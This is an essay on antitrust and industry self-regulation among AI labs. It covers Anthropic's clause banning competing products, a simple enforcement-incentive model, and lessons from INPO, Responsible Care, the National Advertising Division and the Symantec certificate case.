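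Other critics think the labs don't need an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new AI. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh other social goals too. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued that the labs already have several legal ways to cooperate.

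The critics are more convincing about joint slowdowns than about warnings. A narrow law on sharing technical signs of an attack would do customers little harm, and it would remove an excuse if labs are really staying silent because they are rivals. An agreement on when to release a model affects every customer, and competitors are badly placed to judge whether their own delay is necessary. A government body could set the delay instead. Similarly, the bill that Johnson described would have NIST write common federal guidance on distillation, which could let each lab apply the same standard without making a deal with its rivals.

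### Whether the ban on competing products is anticompetitive

A lab can restrict competition through its own contracts without conspiring with other labs, as Anthropic and xAI do with their bans on building competing products. An American court would judge such a clause under the rule of reason, because it is an agreement between a seller and its customer. California law is broadly the same. Although a state statute voids contracts that stop people from doing business, the California Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that restrictions between two companies are void only if they are unreasonable.

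Anthropic has a good argument that the clause helps competition. The company could keep Claude to itself, and it may be willing to sell access more widely if customers can't use that access to compete with it. The clause also leaves customers free to build a rival product with another model. A company that copies an expensive model cheaply may discourage others from paying to develop the next one, which would leave customers worse off in the long run.

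The argument on the other side depends on every leading lab having similar terms. Suppose a start-up wants to use an AI model to write some of the code for a better chatbot. If only Anthropic forbade this, the start-up could use GPT or Gemini. But OpenAI and Google also forbid using their models to develop a competing one, so the start-up may have to use an open-weight model, quite possibly a Chinese one. The companies most likely to challenge the leading labs would then have to work with worse tools than a bank or an insurer can use.

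Courts can consider the combined effect of several companies' similar contracts. In *FTC v. Motion Picture Advertising Service* (1953), four companies had exclusive contracts with about three-quarters of the American cinemas that showed advertising films. The Supreme Court let the FTC limit one company's exclusive contracts to a year, partly because the four companies' contracts together left few cinemas open to newcomers. In *Delimitis* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice held that a judge must consider a brewery's contract with a pub alongside other breweries' similar contracts. Neither court required proof that the companies had agreed to use the same terms.

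A challenger would still have to show that newcomers could not enter the market using open-weight models instead, and the success of companies that build on Qwen and Kimi suggests otherwise. The ban on training with a lab's outputs is easier to defend than the ban on competing products, because it targets copying. Anthropic's wider clause could prevent a company from selling a coding assistant even if the company pays for every request and copies nothing. OpenAI and Google sell access to their models without such a clause, so Anthropic would have trouble showing that it needs one.

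## When self-policing has worked in other industries

A lawful, valuable rule can still go unenforced, because the firm that enforces it bears the burden while others get most of the benefit. Nuclear operators, chemical makers, advertisers and browser makers faced this problem before AI labs did. All of them have tried to police their own industries, with very different results.

### When enforcing a rule pays

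Take one lab that is deciding whether to act against a rival. Write $g$ for what the lab would gain commercially from restraining the rival, $B$ for the safety benefit of the rule to society as a whole, and $s$ for the share of that benefit that reaches the lab. Let $k$ be the cost of enforcing the rule and $r$ the cost of the rival's likely retaliation. A lab that follows its own interest will enforce the rule if

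$$g + sB > k + r.$$

Suppose the lab expects enforcing a rule to cost it 10, made up of 6 in investigators, lawyers and lost sales and 4 from the rival's response. A rule that labs must test new models for help with biological weapons might be worth 100 to society but only 4 to this lab, so the lab wouldn't enforce it, even though enforcement would leave society 90 better off. The lab would enforce a ban on building a competing coding tool if keeping a rival out of the market were worth 20 to it, even if the ban were worth nothing to society.

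The fact that a lab enforces a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule makes anyone safer. But a commercial motive can also lead a lab to enforce a good rule. If enforcing the testing rule also won the lab 8 in sales from a careless rival, its total gain would be 12, and it would enforce the rule. A lab whose founders care about strangers' safety for its own sake will act as if its share of the benefit were larger, which also makes it more willing to enforce the rule.

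The risk of retaliation may explain why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor under SpaceX's ownership after cutting off xAI's own programmers. By then Anthropic depended on SpaceX for computing power, so $r$ was higher.

An industry body can change the result by spreading the cost. If 25 firms each receive 4 from the testing rule and split the cost of 10 equally, each pays 0.4 and gains 3.6 overall. But a firm does better still if the other 24 pay. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this free riding, which arises because the harm from a firm's failure to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry and not just on that firm.

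### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays for different reasons. Baptists wanted people to drink less, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted drinkers to buy from them instead. The Baptists supplied the respectable argument for the laws, and both groups got what they wanted when the laws passed.

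Yandle came to this view while reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s. He had expected companies to oppose costly regulations, but found that some feared losing them because the rules protected them from competitors. The theory was about laws, but it also fits the labs' private rules, except that a single lab can have both the moral and the commercial motive. Anthropic may sincerely fear what a careless rival will do with Claude's abilities and also want that rival's customers.

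Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory is more useful for predicting which rules will last than for judging whether they are good. A Sunday closing law might well have reduced drunkenness even though bootleggers liked it. Yandle warned that such a rule is hard to remove if it turns out to do little good, because two groups will defend it for different reasons.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a company can profit from a rule that burdens its competitors. A company that cuts prices to ruin a competitor loses money first and may never recover it. Raising the competitor's costs is safer, because the competitor immediately sells less or charges more, and the company gains even if the competitor survives. A compulsory product standard can raise competitors' costs at almost no cost to a company that already meets it.

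Their model has one large firm and many small ones. Suppose that a rule raises the small firms' cost of serving one more customer by $\Delta MC$ and the large firm's average cost by $\Delta AC$. Let $\sigma$ be the large firm's market share. Let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage by which customers buy less when the price rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_s$ the percentage by which the small firms offer more. Without changing its output, the large firm gains if

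$$\frac{\Delta MC}{1 + \dfrac{1}{1-\sigma}\cdot\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_s}} > \Delta AC.$$

The left side is the rise in the market price. For example, an audit rule might cost small labs \$6 a month per customer but cost a leading lab with half the market only \$1. If $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are both 1, the price rises by \$6 divided by 3, or \$2. Customers therefore pay the leading lab \$1 more than the rule costs it. A ban on open-weight models that are good at hacking would be an extreme case, because it would cost Anthropic nothing and Z.ai a very large amount.

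Companies can also raise a rival's costs by denying it something it needs. *Exclusion and Antitrust*, published in *Regulation*, describes an allegation that in 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from its competitors. Alcoa didn't buy electricity from those utilities. Closing a rival's account is milder because the lab withholds only its own product, but the rival's engineers still have to use a worse one.

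### Four industries

The table compares four attempts at self-policing. In the nuclear and chemical industries, firms worked through a shared body. Advertisers file complaints against each other, and browser makers police the companies whose certificates their users rely on.

| Industry | Rule | Inspector | Sanction | Outside pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear operators | High general standards for running a plant | A shared institute, with engineers on loan from other operators | Poor grades, higher insurance premiums, a report to the regulator | A regulator that can close plants | Large improvements, with several possible causes |
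| US chemical makers | Over 100 management practices, without emission limits | The firms themselves; outside certifiers as well from 2005 | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Public distrust after the Bhopal disaster | No faster fall in pollution; possibly fewer accidents |
| US advertisers | Claims must be truthful and have evidence behind them | Lawyers at a body separate from both companies | A published decision, then referral to a regulator | The FTC | High reported compliance; unknown effect on advertising overall |
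| Browser makers and certificate authorities | Published rules for checking who controls a website | Auditors, browser makers and anyone who reads the public logs | Extra duties, then loss of trust | Users and researchers who can see mistakes | Careless authorities lost their place in browsers |

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident ruined one company's reactor but threatened every other operator, because a frightened public could demand that all reactors close. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants. Its first chairman later said that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," a remark Barnett and King quote in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*. Rees's book,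 the leading study of INPO, describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered whether oil companies should copy the nuclear industry. Its paper *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took a week or two to write and review its report. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors. Another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came for that one inspection. None of these visiting engineers could work for the company under inspection.

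The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) penalized poorly rated plants first by embarrassing their executives. It graded plants from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer also charged lower premiums for plants with top grades. An operator that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere.

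If a company ignored all this, INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. INPO wasn't satisfied with the owner's response and kept pressing. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan to reopen it, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

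#### How much of the improvement was INPO's

The industry's record improved. INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor had produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by the time of his testimony. The average reactor had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*).

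These figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every American operator joined and there were no non-members to compare. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell point out that the NRC also tightened its monitoring after the accident and kept several plants closed for years in the late 1980s. Ownership may have mattered too. About half of the country's reactors later passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power companies, and *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) did a similar analysis with corrected data and found much smaller effects, so the sales are probably not the main explanation.

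INPO also kept its grades secret from the public. This made it easier for operators to be frank, but outsiders couldn't check whether the grades were fair. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, complained that INPO and the NRC hadn't been sceptical enough when inspecting some plants, and that INPO depended on money from the companies it judged.

The nuclear power industry had an unusual advantage because its members had little to gain from each other's accidents. A utility generally sold power in its own territory at a price regulators approved, so a meltdown elsewhere would not have brought it new customers. Good maintenance also made money, because a reactor that doesn't shut down unexpectedly sells more electricity. Every operator therefore received a large share of the benefit of enforcement and had little reason to use the rules against a competitor.

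### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. According to Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations, environmental codes appear in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The American chemical makers' association launched its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

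King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examines the programme's first years. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 required practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

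King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme using the pollution reports that American factories must file with the government. They followed 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated what a factory of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry each year, then scored each factory by how far it was above or below that figure.

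Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. That gap disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between factories, so it is safer to conclude that membership didn't help than that it slowed improvement. Pollution across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and without a comparison between members and non-members, the association could have presented that drop as a success of its code.

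The weak rules explain this fairly well, since a dirty company could join, share the clean companies' good reputation and change little. Later research supports that explanation for pollution but not for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 member plants, a drop of 69.3%. A different method gave an estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

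One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion injures a company's own workers, destroys its equipment and appears on the news, while a small rise in emissions does none of this. So even a company only half committed to a code has good reasons to prevent explosions.

#### A better reputation without cleaner factories

Barnett and King studied the programme's effect on shareholders by measuring how other chemical companies' shares moved in the five days after an accident. Before Bhopal, the average accident at one company lowered the value of others in the same business by about 0.3%. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1%, which confirms that each company's value had come to depend more on the others' safety. Once Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible.

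Investors had therefore stopped punishing the industry for one member's accident, although King and Lenox had found no sign that members were cleaning up faster than other firms. Fewer serious accidents might explain some of the change in investors' reaction, but the calculation controlled for deaths and injuries. Barnett and King suggest that the programme reassured people by being more open and organising a quick response when something went wrong. Those measures are of some use to the public, but the case also shows that an industry body can relieve the pressure for reform without delivering much reform.

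#### What outside certification changed

The association had already begun to toughen the programme. In 2002 Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005 every member also needed an outside certificate. Andrew King, who had helped expose the earlier weaknesses, listed checks by third parties among the features of better programmes, along with an outside threat and impartial evaluation, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

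The third-party certificates made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found none. The certificates might have had an effect too small for these methods to detect, but they clearly did not transform the industry.

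An inspector can confirm only what the rule requires. If the rule requires only a system for managing waste, an honest inspector will pass a company that has a good system and a dirty factory. Outside inspection is therefore much less useful without a demanding standard and a penalty for failing it. The same problem could weaken the White House accord on AI, which requires each lab to have an outside auditor but doesn't set a level of risk at which a model fails.

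### Advertisers who report each other

Advertisers, unlike nuclear operators, have a strong reason to challenge each other, because a company that exaggerates its claims may take customers from its rivals. In 1971 the American advertising industry created the National Advertising Division, which decides whether national advertisements are truthful and backed by enough evidence. Competitors bring most of its cases, though it can also open its own.

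The process resembles a small, quick court case. The challenger pays a fee and explains what is wrong with the advertisement. The advertiser has to produce evidence for its claim, and may show trade secrets to the Division's lawyers without showing them to the challenger. The lawyers then publish their decision and the reasons for it. Either side can appeal to a panel that includes people from other advertisers, an advertising agency and the public. The Division can't fine anyone. If a company refuses to take part or follow the decision, the Division can refer the case to the FTC, which has legal power over deceptive advertising.

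T-Mobile used the process against AT&T, which had advertised an improved version of its fourth-generation mobile network as "5G Evolution". T-Mobile complained that customers would think they were getting fifth-generation service. The Division agreed, and the appeal panel did too in May 2020. AT&T said it disagreed but would stop making the claim in its advertising, although it kept a "5GE" symbol on customers' phones.

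T-Mobile was presumably trying to protect its sales. That motive did no harm, because T-Mobile could win only by showing that AT&T's claim was misleading, and a ruling on that question helped anyone choosing a phone company. If AT&T had been telling the truth, T-Mobile would have wasted the money it spent on the challenge.

A neutral judge therefore changes which complaints are worth making. Suppose that winning a case would bring the challenger 20 in sales, bringing it costs 10, and $p$ is the chance of winning. If the challenger gets no other benefit, it should complain only if

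$$20p > 10.$$

The company brings a well-founded complaint with an 80% chance of success, because its expected value is 16, but not a baseless one with a 10% chance, which is worth only 2. When Anthropic judges its own complaint against a customer, the only comparable deterrent to acting on weak evidence is the risk of losing honest customers.

The Division has long reported that more than 90% of companies follow its decisions. That is impressive for a body that can't punish companies, but it doesn't show that advertising as a whole became more honest. A company might follow every decision and still invent a new exaggeration each month. Rivals also have little reason to challenge a claim they all make. If every phone company overstated its coverage in the same way, none would gain much by asking the Division to investigate, so it matters that the Division can open its own cases.

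Rivals can also misuse the process. The Division forbids companies to use its decisions in their advertising, because otherwise they might bring cases just to get material for attacking a competitor. In October 2025 AT&T sued the organisation that runs the Division, after it told AT&T to stop citing past cases in a campaign against T-Mobile.

### Browsers and certificate authorities

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to confirm that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. It relies on a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, which is supposed to check that its customer controls the web address. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts. Any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority can endanger a bank that has never dealt with it.

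In 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google. Someone used it to spy on internet users in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days of the discovery, and the company went bankrupt within a month.

They couldn't do that so quickly to Symantec, which had issued roughly 30% of the web's valid certificates in early 2015. That September, Google found that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec called it a test and dismissed the employees responsible. Google first penalized Symantec by requiring it to record all its new certificates in public logs from June 2016.

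In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more improper certificates in those public records. Google then investigated and found that Symantec had failed to properly supervise outside firms that checked applications on its behalf. In March Google said that at least 30,000 certificates were affected. Symantec replied that only 127 were improper and that Google was exaggerating. The figures differed partly because Google counted every certificate from a partner whose checks it no longer trusted.

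The browser makers debated the penalty with Symantec and others for months, largely on a public mailing list. Google decided to stop trusting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, followed roughly the same timetable. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a roughly 30% stake in the combined business. Thousands of websites that had done nothing wrong had to replace their certificates, but they had more than a year to do it.

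Google had announced its own certificate authority in January 2017, two months before it accused Symantec, so it may have had a commercial interest in a rival's fall. Its case was still credible because others could check it. Anyone could look up many of the certificates, the rules were public, and Mozilla, which competed with Google in browsers, reached much the same conclusion.

There is no good estimate of how many attacks the sanction against Symantec prevented, and the company's improper certificates had caused no known harm to users. But the sanction worked as a penalty, because it removed a large company from the business and showed the remaining certificate authorities what would happen if they were careless.

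Browser makers could also apply their penalty more easily than AI labs can apply most of theirs. Every certificate authority needs browsers to accept its certificates, and it can't evade a browser maker's decision by opening accounts under false names. A programmer who loses access to Claude can use GPT instead, but a certificate that Chrome won't accept is nearly worthless.

### How AI labs compare

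#### Exposure to each other's accidents

Each AI lab's future depends to some extent on how other labs behave, so each has a reason to worry about the least careful one. If someone killed thousands of people with a model's help, governments would probably impose strict new laws on every developer, including those that had refused to release anything similar.

The labs also compete for customers in a way that nuclear operators didn't. If ChatGPT had a serious but limited failure, some of its users would move to Claude or Gemini the same day. A competitor might therefore welcome a scandal large enough to frighten customers but too small to bring new laws. The contrast with nuclear operators is sharper when the labs are in different countries. An accident with a Chinese model might lead Washington to ban Chinese models, which would help American labs.

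Researchers could apply Barnett and King's method to AI by recording how the shares of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta moved after another lab disclosed a serious safety failure. If the shares fell, the companies would have a common interest in preventing the next failure. If they rose, each company would have a reason to publicise its rivals' failures, but much less reason to help prevent them.

#### An inspector who isn't a competitor

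No organization inspects AI labs the way INPO inspects reactors. The Frontier Model Forum passes on warnings, but it doesn't grade its members or send teams into their offices. INPO's teams would be hard to copy exactly, because an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that Anthropic spends heavily to protect. The Oil Spill Commission saw the same obstacle in the oil industry, where companies feared that inspections would reveal their technology. It recommended a new safety institute anyway, and insisted that the institute be separate from the industry's lobbying group.

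Hiring permanent inspectors who don't work for a rival lab would solve much of the problem. INPO paid its own staff industry salaries so that it could hire experts as good as those they inspected. An AI inspectorate would have to do the same. That would be expensive, but the cost would be small compared with what the labs spend on computing power.

#### Penalties between a complaint and a ban

The labs mostly choose between public criticism, which does the accused little harm, and closing an account, which can disrupt an innocent company overnight. INPO and the browser makers had several steps in between. A lab could give a customer suspected of distillation a written warning, then lower the number of requests it may send, then require an independent check of how it uses the answers, and close the account only if that failed. The customer would have time to show that the lab was mistaken,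 and the lab would risk less by acting early.

Penalties for safety failures could escalate in a similar way. A lab that released a model without a safety report might first have to explain the omission publicly. If it released another model without a report, cloud companies might delay offering its next one until an outsider had tested it. Each cloud company would have to decide independently, because an agreement among them could resemble the boycott that the Supreme Court condemned in the Fashion Originators' Guild case. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop their own models, so they would be less neutral than Mozilla was towards Symantec.

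#### A regulator behind the industry

Joseph Rees called the NRC the nuclear industry's "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox repeat the phrase to explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care had not. INPO seldom needed the NRC, but everyone knew the NRC was there. A nuclear plant can't run without a federal licence, and INPO's reports could help put that licence at risk. No American agency licenses AI models, so a lab that ignored an AI version of INPO might lose only some goodwill.

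The FTC is the closest thing to such a regulator, at least for what labs tell customers. A company that advertises a safety test it never carried out could be deceiving customers, and the FTC already acts against deception. It has much less power over a lab that makes no promises and quietly releases a dangerous model.

#### A neutral judge for labs' accusations

The advertising system would be easier to adapt than INPO, because it works among companies that dislike each other and doesn't need inspectors in anyone's offices. It has already dealt with AI products. In April 2025, the National Advertising Division recommended that Apple change or drop its claim that Apple Intelligence features were "available now", when some had not been available at launch. A lab that thought a competitor was advertising false safety results could bring a complaint today, although a technical report might not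 count as advertising.

A similar body could hear accusations of distillation, with confidential access to both the accuser's account records and the accused company's training records. Anthropic could still have a purely commercial motive, as T-Mobile presumably did, but it would have to prove its case.

The public standard would need to be chosen as carefully as the judges. If the body applied the labs' existing contracts, it would mainly rule on whether someone had built a competing product. To protect safety, it would also have to hear complaints that a lab had released a model without the tests it had promised, or had misreported the results. Rivals would have a commercial reason to bring those complaints too, and the expertise to spot such violations.

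DeepSeek and Moonshot might refuse to take part, because an American body couldn't compel them and might share its findings with a government that was considering sanctions. They would be more likely to cooperate with a panel that had Chinese members or was based in a third country. American labs accused of the same conduct would find it harder to refuse, particularly if the body referred companies that didn't respond to the FTC. Its first case could be xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models, which Musk has partly admitted.
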